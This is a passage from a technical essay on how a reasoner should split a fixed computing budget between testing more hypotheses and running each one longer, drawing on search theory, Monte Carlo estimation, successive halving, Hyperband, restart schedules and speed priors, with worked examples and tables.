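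*On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) sets out the general solution that Lawrence Stone published in 1975. The searcher adds effort wherever the prior probability times the current rate of detection is highest, and stops when the effort runs out. This is the condition $w_i F'(T_i) = \lambda$ again, and places where the product never reaches $\lambda$ get no effort. Stone's theorem requires returns that diminish from the start, whereas $1 - t^{-a}$ gives no return on the first step, so run lengths in the previous derivation jump from zero to two instead of rising smoothly.

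The exponential case has a neat translation. Suppose that each step gives the true program an even chance of finishing if it has not finished already, which is close to the main example that Calude and Stay used for halting times. The t-th step on a program of L bits then finds it with probability $2^{-L} \times 2^{-t}$, so the reasoner should take all steps for which L + t is no greater than some limit. With $2^{20}$ steps and every bit string counted, the limit is 19, and a program of L bits gets

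$$19 - L \text{ steps.}$$

One-bit programs get 18 steps each, 18-bit programs get one, and 40 steps are left over. Under these assumptions, nearly all the time goes to testing more programs rather than running each one longer. If the search fails, every program examined has the same remaining weight, $2^{-19}$. Hong similarly proves that, for any continuous prior with exponential detection, the posterior is flat over the whole area searched, and further effort in that area should be spread evenly.

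Hong calls a search plan uniformly optimal if it maximises the chance of success at every moment. With such a plan, a larger budget only adds to the effort already spent, so the plan is still optimal for the time used if the budget is cut partway through. A reasoner that can pause and resume its programs could follow such a plan without knowing its deadline, and would avoid the restarts that Levin's phases need.

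The theory worked in the search for the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968. Analysts made a probability map from several accounts of how it might have been lost, and INFORMS reports that the search team found the wreck within 200 yards of the map's most probable cell. Koopman, however, objected to subjective probabilities, and Stone replied that the theory's results are hard to apply without them. Hong goes further, arguing that the target's location has no true distribution. A prior based on program length has a similar weakness, since it depends on the choice of universal machine.

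### A million steps under three assumptions

Suppose that the true program is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 30 bits, as it is when every bit string of length $L$ counts as a program and has weight proportional to $2^{-L}$. The table shows how the chance of finding it with $2^{20}$ steps depends on the division.

| Division of the budget | Even chance of finishing at each step | F(t) = 1 − 1/t | Running time even on a log scale up to $2^{20}$ |
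|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, up to 9 bits, 1,026 steps each | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Equal, up to 15 bits, 16 steps each | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 19 − L steps, up to 18 bits | 57% | 48% | 9% |
| Square root of weight, up to 17 bits | 55% | 52% | 15% |
| Levin's phase 16 | 51% | 47% | 20% |

The square-root division gives about 600 steps to each 1-bit program and two to each 17-bit program. It is the best of the five when F(t) = 1 − 1/t, but it beats Levin's phase by only 5 percentage points. Levin's phase loses about a tenth of the best available chance in the first two columns and does best in the third. The division designed for exponential running times loses more than half of the available chance if running times are spread on a log scale. A reasoner who knows little about running times therefore risks less with Levin's phase.

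Equal allocation can match Levin's result in the first two columns if the reasoner picks a good length limit. Choosing 9 bits instead of 15 makes its result at least 17 percentage points worse, a bigger gap than any between the better schemes.

The small Turing machines described earlier suggest that long running times are rare. If the chance of finishing within t steps were 1 − 1/t, about 0.2% of the halting machines would have stopped between step 500 and step 5,000. In the sample of 12.3 billion, only 50 did. This favours testing many hypotheses with short runs. But those machines only had to halt on a blank tape, and a program that must reproduce a long record before it predicts cannot finish that quickly.

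### Probability divided by cost

A reasoner that knows how long each candidate takes doesn't need a distribution of running times. Solomonoff gave a simple rule for this case in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), much of which he had presented at a workshop in August 1984. He imagines a gambling house where every bet has the same big prize. Bet i costs $d_i$ dollars, wins with probability $p_i$, and can be made only once. Taking the bets in decreasing order of $p_i/d_i$ minimizes the average amount spent before winning. If each bet takes time $t_i$ instead of money, the best order is decreasing $p_i/t_i$.

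To see why, compare two neighbouring bets. Taking i before j costs $d_i + (1-p_i)d_j$ on average, and the reverse order costs $d_j + (1-p_j)d_i$. The first order costs less exactly when $p_i/d_i$ is larger than $p_j/d_j$. For example, a candidate that takes one step and has a 10% chance of success should come before one that takes ten steps and has a 50% chance. That order takes 10 steps on average, because the second candidate runs only if the first fails. The reverse order takes 10.5.

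Running times are rarely known in advance. Solomonoff therefore falls back on Levin search, with each candidate's probability $p_i$ in place of $2^{-L}$. He argues that this takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method if the probabilities reflect everything the searcher knows and only a trial can reveal a candidate's running time.

In the earlier derivation, if running times are spread evenly on a log scale, the next step should go to the program with the highest $w_i/T_i$. This is Solomonoff's ratio, with the time spent so far replacing the unknown total time.

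Choosing the candidate with the best ratio of chance to running time can minimise the average time to success without maximising the chance of success by a deadline. Suppose the budget is 10 steps. Candidate A takes 6 steps and has a 30% chance of success, while B and C take 5 steps each and have a 20% chance each. A has the best ratio, but running it leaves only 4 steps, too few for B or C. Running B and C instead gives a 40% chance of success.

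*The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma in the Theory of Discrete Search* (Kadane, 1967) shows that this difficulty disappears if the final search can be done in part, using a fraction of its share of the budget for the same fraction of its chance of success. In the paper, an object is hidden in one of several boxes, and each search of a box may overlook it. With a partial final search allowed, the best plan under a fixed budget includes every search whose chance of success per unit of budget exceeds a threshold, and none below it. In the example, this would give 30% plus four fifths of 20%, or 46%, which is an upper limit on what whole runs can achieve. When each search uses little of the budget, the best plan made of whole searches comes close to this limit.

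Kadane's result also requires that the ratio never rise from one search of a box to the next. A program breaks this condition when its early steps cannot succeed. The reasoner then has to judge the opening steps as a single block, as with the minimum of two steps above.

### When longer runs give better estimates

Many hypotheses give useful predictions before their computation finishes. For example, a reasoner may simulate an epidemic model a few times to estimate the chance of an outbreak, and more simulations make the estimate more precise. If the reasoner also draws the models at random from a large set, error can come both from drawing too few models and from running too few simulations of each.

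Statisticians call this nested Monte Carlo. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse the case where the reasoner applies some function to each model's estimate and averages the results. In their notation and the terms used here, N models with T simulations each give a mean squared error of about

$$\frac{c_1}{N} + \frac{c_2}{T^2}$$

if the function is smooth. The constants depend on the problem. The 1/N term is ordinary sampling error. The other term is a bias, which comes from the curvature of the function. The average logarithm of a noisy estimate, for instance, is lower than the logarithm of the true value. The noise in each estimate has a variance proportional to 1/T, so the bias is also proportional to 1/T, and squaring it gives $1/T^2$.

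Substituting T = B/N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

$$N = \left(\frac{c_1 B^2}{2c_2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad T = \left(\frac{2c_2 B}{c_1}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the budget grows eightfold, it is therefore best to test four times as many hypotheses and run each twice as long. With both constants equal to 1 and a budget of about 2,000 simulations, the error depends on the split as follows.

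| Hypotheses | Simulations of each | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 125 | 16 | 0.012 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.023 |

Testing 1,000 hypotheses twice each is about twenty times worse than the best split. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) makes the related point that the error has a floor if the number of inner simulations stays fixed. With two simulations per hypothesis, the floor here is 0.25, however many hypotheses the reasoner adds.

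The best split depends on the form of the function. If the function is not smooth but has a bounded slope, Rainforth and colleagues can guarantee only an error of order 1/N + 1/T, and the best split under that bound is 45 hypotheses with 45 simulations each. If the function is linear, there is no bias, because errors above and below the true value cancel in the average. One simulation of each hypothesis is then enough, and the rest of the budget should go to testing more hypotheses. Averaging the hypotheses' forecasts is an example of the linear case. The function is nonlinear when a reasoner calculates how much it is likely to learn from an experiment, because that calculation takes the logarithm of each forecast.

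The conflict also disappears when there are only a few hypotheses. If the same ones keep coming up in the sample, the reasoner can pool the simulations of each, and the error again falls in proportion to 1/N.

Nesting several layers deep, as when one simulated agent has to simulate another, takes much more computing time. Even with the best split, reducing the error tenfold requires 10 times the budget without nesting, about 32 times with one nested layer, 100 times with two and 316 times with three.

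This theory doesn't help with a program that has not produced any output, because the theory assumes that even one simulation gives a noisy but usable answer, and that more simulations bring the answer closer to the truth at a known rate.

### When rough likelihoods are good enough

Noise does less harm in another common method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a random move from the current hypothesis to another. It always accepts a move to a more probable hypothesis and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one, with a correction if some moves are proposed more often than their reverse. In the long run, it spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to that hypothesis's posterior probability. Each proposed move requires computing the likelihood of the data under the new hypothesis, which may take a long simulation.

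If the algorithm uses an estimated likelihood that is right on average, the long-run proportions are still exactly right, however noisy the estimate. Noise only slows the algorithm down, because it stays too long on a hypothesis whose likelihood it has overestimated. Running more simulations per hypothesis reduces this problem but leaves time for fewer moves.

Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo*, work out the best compromise between testing more hypotheses and estimating each likelihood more precisely. They measure noise by σ, the standard deviation of the estimated log-likelihood, and assume that the computing time per estimate is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. The best σ is about 0.92 if the algorithm proposes perfectly chosen hypotheses, and about 1.68 if it would move very inefficiently even with exact likelihoods. They suggest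 about 1.2, since a reasoner usually can't tell which case applies.

At σ = 1.2, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is a surprisingly rough standard, and greater precision is a poor use of time. In the inefficient case, their formula gives a relative computing time of

$$\frac{1}{2\,\Phi(-\sigma/\sqrt{2})\,\sigma^2},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 1.5 at the best σ, 106 at σ = 0.1 and 13 at σ = 4. Near-exact likelihoods would take 70 times as long as necessary, and very rough ones about 9 times.

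The compromise value of 1.2 takes about 14% more computing time than the best choice when the algorithm is efficient, and 16% more when it is inefficient. Choosing 1.68 when the algorithm is efficient would more than double the relative computing time, from 5.36 to 12.73. Choosing the best value for the efficient case when the algorithm is inefficient would raise it by about half, from 1.51 to 2.29. A reasoner who is unsure which case applies should therefore lean towards longer runs.

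Doucet and colleagues checked their assumptions on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. To keep σ near 1, they needed 4 simulated paths for 40 days of data, 80 for 300 days and 700 for 2,700 days. The number of simulations per hypothesis has to grow with the amount of data. They assumed normally distributed noise, which fitted the two longer records well but not the 40-day record, so the recommended values are less reliable for small data sets.

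### Picking one option from many

Sometimes the reasoner only has to choose. It might have 100 trials to compare many suppliers before buying from one of them. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* describes this as the breadth–depth dilemma, in which the chooser must decide, before seeing any results, how many options to examine and for how long. Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues analysed a model of the problem in 2020.

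A simple version can be solved exactly. Each option succeeds with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After T trials of an option, every number of successes k from 0 to T is equally likely, and the expected success rate is (k + 1)/(T + 2). If the reasoner tests N options and picks the one with the most successes, its expected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{T+2}\left[\,T+1-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(\frac{j}{T+1}\right)^{N}\right].$$

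| Options tested | Trials of each | Expected success rate of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.853 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.871 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.817 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.663 |

A reasoner with 100 trials could test 100 options once each, but about half would succeed and it couldn't tell those apart. If it tests two options 50 times each, it knows both well, but probably neither is outstanding. For a large budget, the best number of options is about 1.1 times the square root of the number of trials, so a budget 100 times larger should be spread over ten times as many options. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also found a square-root rule. The exact number isn't critical, since with 100 trials anything from 9 to 16 options comes within 0.01 of the best result.

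With a small budget, it can be better to test more options once each than fewer options twice. With four trials, testing four options once and choosing the best gives an expected success rate of 0.646, compared with 0.611 for testing two options twice. With six trials, testing three options twice is slightly better, at 0.667 compared with 0.661 for testing six once. This switch comes at a smaller budget when good options are common than when they are rare. It comes at four trials if the average success rate is 3/4 (with probability density proportional to the square of the success rate), and at twelve in the mirror-image case, where the average is 1/4.

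People seem to behave in roughly this way. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022) studies the question in people. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that people come close to the best policy and adjust their search to their capacity and to how common good options are. In everyday choices, people quickly narrow many options to between two and five, according to studies cited in the paper on accumulator models. In the simple model, the best number is five for a budget of 20 trials.

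The square-root rule assumes that the options are unrelated. When each option contains many others, as when a traveller picks a country, then a city, then a restaurant, *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* favours exploring a few options deeply over exploring many shallowly.

### One sample per decision

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) considers a decision-maker who draws hypotheses at random according to their posterior probabilities and acts on the sample. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, the best long-run strategy may be to make many quick decisions, each based on very few samples.

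A choice between two answers shows why. Let q be the posterior probability that the first answer is right, and suppose that across decisions q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Someone who knows q and picks the more probable answer is right with probability

$$\int_0^1 \max(q,\,1-q)\,dq = \frac{3}{4}.$$

Someone who draws one sample and follows it is right when the sample and the truth agree, with probability

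$$\int_0^1 \left[q^2+(1-q)^2\right]dq = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Following the majority of three samples gives an accuracy of 0.70, and following the majority of five gives about 0.714. A single sample gives two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

A second or third sample is more worthwhile when the rest of the decision takes longer or when wrong answers are penalized. Suppose that each right answer earns a fixed reward, a wrong one brings no penalty, and the rest of the decision takes as long as A samples. On average, one sample earns 2/3 of the reward per A + 1 units of time and three samples earn 0.7 per A + 3 units, so one is better than three whenever A is below 39. If A is below 3, guessing without any sample is better still. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, one sample is better than three only when A is below 9.

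A single sample is also a poor basis for a forecast. A reasoner that gave its sampled answer a probability of one would be wrong a third of the time and have an infinite log loss. These figures also assume that the reasoner can sample directly from the posterior. When the hypotheses are programs, drawing one sample may require first running and weighting a large number of them, which is most of the work that sampling was meant to avoid.

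The theory has a rival as an account of human thinking. An earlier experiment found that people's predictions of everyday quantities such as lifespans matched ideal Bayesian ones. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that these predictions were averages over many people, and built a simple heuristic model in which each individual has only a sample. Good average predictions therefore don't show that any individual carries out, or even samples from, a full Bayesian calculation.

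Rare disasters are the most serious problem for a small sample. Ten samples miss an event with a probability of 1% about 90% of the time, even if the event would outweigh everything else in the decision. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* offers an explanation for why people overestimate extreme events that come easily to mind. It suggests that a decision-maker with little time may do well to consider such events more often than their probability warrants.

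## Does it help to decide as the runs proceed?

Deciding as the runs proceed helps a great deal when the early part of a run is good evidence of how it will end. The reasoner can then stop poor hypotheses early and use the saved steps to test new ones or run the good ones longer. It helps less, and can do harm, when a hypothesis computes for a long time before it shows any result.

### Stopping at the first wrong bit

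If a hypothesis outputs definite bits instead of probabilities, the reasoner can compare each bit with the data as the program writes it, and stop the program at its first error. Suppose that half of the surviving programs fail at each bit. The reasoner then checks all of them on the first bit, half on the second, a quarter on the third and so on, which makes an average of

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots = 2 \text{ bits per program.}$$

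If the data are 1,000 bits long and each bit takes one step, a full run takes 1,000 steps, while a run that stops at its first wrong bit takes two on average. The same number of steps is therefore enough to test about 500 times as many hypotheses. With $2^{20}$ steps, we could run every program of up to 9 bits in full, or roughly every program of up to 18 bits if we stop each run at its first wrong bit. The saving is smaller if the programs' output resembles the data. If only a tenth of the remaining programs fail at each bit, we have to check 10 bits per program on average, and the gain falls to a factor of 100.

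This test cannot refute a program that computes without printing anything. Suppose that 1% of the programs are silent and that the reasoner stops them after 10,000 steps. They add an average of 100 steps per program, so this 1% takes up about 98% of the time. Early refutation shortens the testing of programs that print, but the reasoner still has to decide in advance how long to wait for the silent ones. In a language whose programs print only when they halt, early refutation saves no time before a program halts.

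Hypotheses that output probabilities need a different rule, because one surprising bit only lowers their weight. The reasoner has to compare their scores and decide when one is far enough behind to drop.

### Races between models

*Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1994) gives a method for choosing among many prediction models without testing every model on every data point. The method picks a data point at random, tests all the remaining models on it, and updates each model's average error. It then puts an interval around each average and drops every model whose lowest plausible error is above the highest plausible error of the best model so far.

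The width of the interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Let r be the range of possible errors, m the number of models, N the total number of data points and k the number tested so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within

$$\varepsilon_k = r\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Nm/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of the model's true error throughout the race. The factor Nm is there because the reasoner looks at m averages up to N times, and each look is another chance to be misled. With 95 models, 972 points and δ = 0.01, the averages are accurate to within 29% of the range after 100 points and 9% after all 972. If all the intervals hold, the race cannot drop the best model.

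How many predictions the race saves depends on how much the models differ. In one problem, learning to control a robot arm, full testing took 92,340 predictions, while the race took 15,637 and left 6 of the 95 models. In another, predicting shots on a pool table, the race left 75 of the 95 models and saved only about 10% of the predictions. In every problem, the remaining models included the one that full testing would have chosen.

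The guarantee requires randomly chosen data points, so it suits models that can predict any point separately. A program that generates a sequence must write the first 899 bits before it reaches bit 900, so its early score is based on the first bits rather than a random sample.

### Dropping half at a time

Successive halving runs all the hypotheses briefly, drops the worse half, runs the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. It doesn't need random sampling or intervals. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the algorithm from earlier work on noisy measurements and analysed it for computations whose scores settle at an unknown rate.

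With 64 hypotheses there are six rounds, since $2^6 = 64$. If the budget is 2,304 steps, each round gets 384.

| Round | Hypotheses still running | Extra steps for each | Total steps each has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 42 |
| 4 | 8 | 48 | 90 |
| 5 | 4 | 96 | 186 |
| 6 | 2 | 192 | 378 |

The two programs that reach the final round each get 378 steps, compared with 36 under equal allocation. A program's share of the time depends here on its results, whereas in Levin's phases it depends on the program's length.

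Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that the method finds the best hypothesis if the budget is large enough. Number the n hypotheses from best to worst, and let $\nu_i$ be the loss that hypothesis i would eventually settle at. Let $\gamma^{-1}(a)$ be the number of steps after which every hypothesis's loss is, and stays, within a of its final value. A sufficient budget is anything above

$$2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil \,\max_{i\ge 2}\; i\left(1+\gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\nu_i-\nu_1}{2}\right)\right).$$

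Two losses are in the right order once each is closer to its final value than half the gap between the two final values. The factor i reflects the number of hypotheses still running. When s remain, the best one drops out only if about s/2 others look better, and at least one of those must be far down the true ranking. That hypothesis has a large gap to the best one, so a short run is enough to rank the two correctly. Telling the best hypothesis from those close to it takes long runs, but few hypotheses are left at that stage.

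Suppose the final losses of 64 hypotheses are spaced 1/64 apart, and after t steps each loss is within 1/t of its final value. The formula then gives 3,096 steps. Equal allocation may need 8,192, because every hypothesis has to run long enough to separate the closest two. With 1,024 hypotheses spaced 1/1,024 apart, the formula gives about 82,000 steps, and equal allocation may need about 2.1 million.

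The guarantee assumes the budget is large enough for the slowest hypothesis, which the reasoner usually cannot check. Suppose the best of 64 hypotheses has a loss of 0.5 for its first 30 steps, while it builds a table, and a loss of 0.05 after that. The other 63 settle within five steps at losses between 0.2 and 0.4. If successive halving drops the best hypothesis after six steps, equal allocation with the same budget would have run it for 36 steps and chosen it. Successive halving would have to run every hypothesis for 31 steps in the first round to keep the best one, which takes 11,904 steps over all rounds, compared with 1,984 for equal allocation.

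Early refutation wastes time on slow starters because it never stops a silent program, while successive halving drops them because it treats a lack of progress as failure. Jamieson and Talwalkar acknowledge that unless we know how fast the scores settle, no method can rule out any hypothesis for certain. A reasoner that makes many forecasts can reduce the damage by pausing programs that fall behind instead of deleting them. If a paused program counts as abstaining, it keeps its weight and can return when there is time to run it.

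Their experiments used hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that someone chooses before training, such as the size of its steps. Each setting corresponds to a hypothesis, and each bit of training corresponds to a step. On a film-rating problem with 64 settings, equal allocation took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach the same error. In another test, some algorithms that rescored the settings after every training step needed only a quarter to half as many steps as most of the others, but successive halving took less time to run. In the example above, it computes 126 scores, while rescoring after every step would require 2,304.

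### Hedging over the number of hypotheses

Successive halving still needs the number of hypotheses as an input. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) call this the "n versus B/n" problem, where n is the number of candidates, B is the budget, and B/n is the average run length. They say n should be large if good candidates stand out early or are rare, and small if scores settle slowly or the candidates are nearly equal. The reasoner usually learns which of these conditions hold only by running the candidates.

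Their algorithm, Hyperband, tries several values of n and gives each about the same budget. In their main example, each candidate can get at most 81 units of training. The most aggressive of five schedules starts 81 candidates with one unit each and keeps the best third after each round, until one candidate receives the full 81 units. The most cautious trains all five of its candidates for the full 81 units. The other three schedules fall in between. Hyperband then returns the best candidate found by any of the five schedules.

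This hedge adds about as much computing time as Levin's phases, where the right program length gets 1/i of the time in phase i. Hyperband's theoretical version tries n = 2, 4, 8 and so on for each budget B, so the right n gets roughly 1/log₂ B of the budget. With a million steps, both schemes use roughly 16 to 20 times as many steps as a reasoner who already knew the right split would need. If the deadline is unknown, Hyperband doubles its budget repeatedly, which adds at most another factor of about two, as restarting does for Levin's phases. In practice, Hyperband's hedge adds less computing time because five schedules are usually enough.

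Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with random search, which trains every candidate fully, and with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next candidate. On three image-recognition tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, although a Bayesian method with early stopping did better on one. In a task where training time grew with the square of the amount of data, Hyperband was over 30 times as fast as the Bayesian methods and 70 times as fast as random search. Its first schedule tested more than 250 candidates in about 20 minutes, while the other methods tested three. On a task with only three settings to tune, Hyperband was about 6 times as fast as random search, because random search covers a small space well.

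Deciding as the runs proceeded gave no significant gain across 117 data sets. Many of these took only seconds to train on, so starting a candidate took nearly as long as finishing it, and random search with twice the computing time ranked first. In most of the other experiments, repeating only the most aggressive schedule did better than hedging across all the schedules. Li and colleagues remark that in hindsight they should have used only that schedule, but they could not have known this beforehand. The results are good evidence for short first runs when training neural networks, where early scores are informative, but weaker evidence for short first runs of arbitrary programs, which may show nothing until they finish.

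Later work has combined early stopping with a better choice of candidates. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a version of Hyperband that starts with random candidates, fits a statistical model to their results, and uses the model to propose new ones.

### How many candidates to draw

Statisticians call a set of options with unknown payoffs a bandit, after the slot machine, and each option an arm. When the reasoner can always draw another hypothesis at random, the bandit has infinitely many arms, and the reasoner can use bandit theory to estimate how many to draw.

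Suppose that the reasoner wants a hypothesis whose loss is within Δ of the best possible, and that a random hypothesis is that good with probability $\Delta^\beta$. A larger β means that good hypotheses are rarer. The chance that n draws all miss is about $e^{-n\Delta^\beta}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

$$n = \Delta^{-\beta}\ln(1/\delta).$$

With β = 2, Δ = 0.1 and a risk of 5%, the reasoner should draw about 300 hypotheses.

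The search also has to run hypotheses long enough to recognise a good one. Suppose that a score comes within Δ of its final value after $\Delta^{-\alpha}$ steps, so scores converge more slowly when α is larger. Li and colleagues show that equal allocation needs a budget proportional to $\Delta^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$, while successive halving needs about $\Delta^{-\max(\alpha,\beta)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If α and β are both 2, reducing Δ by half multiplies the required budget by 16 under equal allocation and by about 4 under successive halving.

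Solving these formulas for n shows how the number of hypotheses should grow with the budget. The table gives the increase in n when the budget grows 100-fold, again without the logarithmic factors.

| Slowness of runs (α) | Rarity of good hypotheses (β) | Equal allocation | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 2 | 1 | 5 times as many | 10 times as many |
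| 1 | 2 | 22 times as many | 100 times as many |

The first row under equal allocation is the square-root rule for choosing one option from many. In all three cases, being able to drop hypotheses early shifts the best division of computing time towards testing more hypotheses. When good hypotheses are at least as hard to find as they are to recognise, nearly all of any additional computing time should go to drawing more hypotheses, so the average run barely gets longer.

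Hyperband comes within logarithmic factors of these rates and does not need α or β as inputs. For scores that are averages of random trials, Alexandra Carpentier and Michal Valko proved a lower bound in 2015 that applies to any method. Hyperband's guarantee also matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, without having to estimate β first as their own algorithm does.

### Restarting a run of random length

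Las Vegas algorithms make random choices and always give a correct answer in the end, but the time they take is unpredictable. One example is a random search for a program that fits the data. If a run takes too long, the reasoner can restart it with new random choices.

Suppose a run finishes after 10 steps with probability 1/10 and otherwise takes a million steps. Without restarts, it takes about 900,000 steps on average. If the reasoner restarts it every 10 steps, it needs ten attempts on average, or 100 steps.

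Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found in 1993 how to do nearly as well without knowing the right cut-off. Their schedule uses runs of

$$1,1,2,1,1,2,4,1,1,2,1,1,2,4,8,\dots$$

steps. Every time a new longest run ends, the schedule has spent equal total time on each run length so far. By the end of the first 64-step run it has used 448 steps, 64 on each of seven run lengths. Seven of its runs have lasted at least 10 steps, so the chance of success is 52%. A reasoner who knew the best cut-off would have reached the same chance in 70 steps.

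*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates the general result. Let Q(q) be the time within which a run finishes with probability q. The best possible average time ℓ equals the smallest value of Q(q)/q, up to a constant factor. In the example, that smallest value is 10/0.1 = 100. The universal schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ.

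A reasoner that faces many similar problems can improve on the universal schedule by learning from the earlier ones. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives algorithms for this, including some that adjust the schedule as new problems arrive.

Restarting doesn't help a deterministic program, which repeats the same steps each time, and it can slow down a random one. If every run takes between 900 and 1,000 steps, the schedule wastes a lot of work before its first run of 1,024 steps.

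### When is one more step worth its cost?

Races and halving rules compare hypotheses with one another. A more general approach is to estimate how much the next step of computation would improve the final forecast or decision. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) defines the value of a computation as the improvement it brings to the solution minus the loss from the time it takes. The reasoner should continue a run only if this value is positive. With a fixed budget, the loss is the improvement the same step would have brought if used on another hypothesis.

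Suppose that a program has reproduced all the data and needs another 100 steps to work out the next bit. It holds half of the weight. The finished programs hold the other half and together give 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each, and the slow program seems equally likely to output either. If the reasoner forecasts now, its expected log loss is ln 2, about 0.693. If it waits, it will give the slow program's bit a probability of 0.75, and its expected loss will be about 0.562. Waiting reduces the expected loss by 0.131. If each step adds a penalty of 0.001 to the loss, the 100 steps add 0.1, which is less than the reduction, so the run is worth finishing.

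This calculation covers the whole run. A common shortcut is to value each step as if it were the last one before the decision. The slow program's next step will print nothing, so under this rule the step is worth −0.001 and the reasoner stops at once. The reasoner would also stop if it applied the rule after 50 steps or after 98.

The shortcut can stop too soon even when every step gives a result. Suppose the reasoner must choose between an option that succeeds 70% of the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One successful trial of the unknown option raises its expected rate only to 2/3, still below 70%, so a single trial appears worthless. But two trials both succeed with probability 1/3, and they raise the expected rate to 3/4, which is 0.05 above the known option. If the reasoner makes the second trial only after a success, it makes 1.5 trials on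 average and has an expected gain of 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The plan is worth following whenever the time a trial takes is worth less than a gain of about 0.011 in the success rate.

The artificial intelligence researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the one-step rule for game-playing programs. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they admit that the rule's assumption does not hold in general. Their program still soundly beat a standard search method at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

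Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late: whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy would also continue. They propose a better shortcut, which considers any number of further computations but only on one option at a time. In tests with 25 options, it clearly did better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single trial could change the choice. A related method for valuing computations won up to 64% of its small-board Go games against a standard program that ran the same number of simulated games.

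### The cost of deciding what to compute

The reasoner could avoid these errors by working out the best policy exactly, but that takes computing time too. In the example with a known success rate of 70%, perfect knowledge of the other option would raise the expected success rate by only 0.045. If each trial counts as a loss of 0.001, the best policy therefore makes at most 45 trials on average, and Hay and colleagues' bound shows that it never makes more than 207. To find that policy, the reasoner has to work backwards through about 22,000 combinations of successes and failures. This makes sense if each trial is an hour-long simulation, but not if it is a few steps of a short program. With several unknown options, the numbers of combinations for each option are multiplied together.

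*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that deciding optimally when to stop planning is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. Even that increase may take far more time than the reasoner has, and Lin concludes that such optimal decisions are impractical in general. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner that chooses its computations perfectly will often do worse than one that doesn't choose at all, because both reach the same answer and the second uses less computation. A selection method that takes little computation can still beat both. Most recent studies use greedy or approximate rules, according to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), which itself looks for ways to solve larger problems.

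Learning a rule in advance can reduce the computing time spent on these decisions. *Learning to select computations* (2017) estimates the value of a computation, before any deduction for the time it takes, from two quantities that are easier to estimate and usually lie on either side of it. The lower one is the improvement if the reasoner decides immediately afterwards, and the upper one is the improvement from perfect information. For the slow program with 100 steps to go, the lower figure is zero, which is why the one-step rule stops. The method learns from practice problems where to place its estimate between the two limits. A reasoner that makes thousands of similar forecasts can spread the practice time over all of them, but one with a single forecast to make has to take it from the time available for its runs.

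## Can the prior itself penalise slow hypotheses?

A reasoner can put running time into the prior instead of deciding when to stop each program. A speed prior halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles, so slow programs still count, but less. This makes the forecast computable. It also changes the reasoner's beliefs, because a slow program may get less weight than a faster one that it would outweigh under Solomonoff's prior M.

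### Two ways to weigh time

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that Filan and colleagues call S_Fast, which gives phase i of Levin's search a weight of $2^{-i}$:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \text{ outputs } x \text{ in phase } i} 2^{-|p|}.$$

A program that outputs x in phase i does so again in every later phase, and the weights of all these phases add up to $2 \times 2^{-i}$. The first successful phase is the program's Kt-cost, |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. The program therefore contributes at least

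$$\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t}$$

and at most twice that. Length counts twice because a long program is less likely to come from coin flips and also gets less time in each phase.

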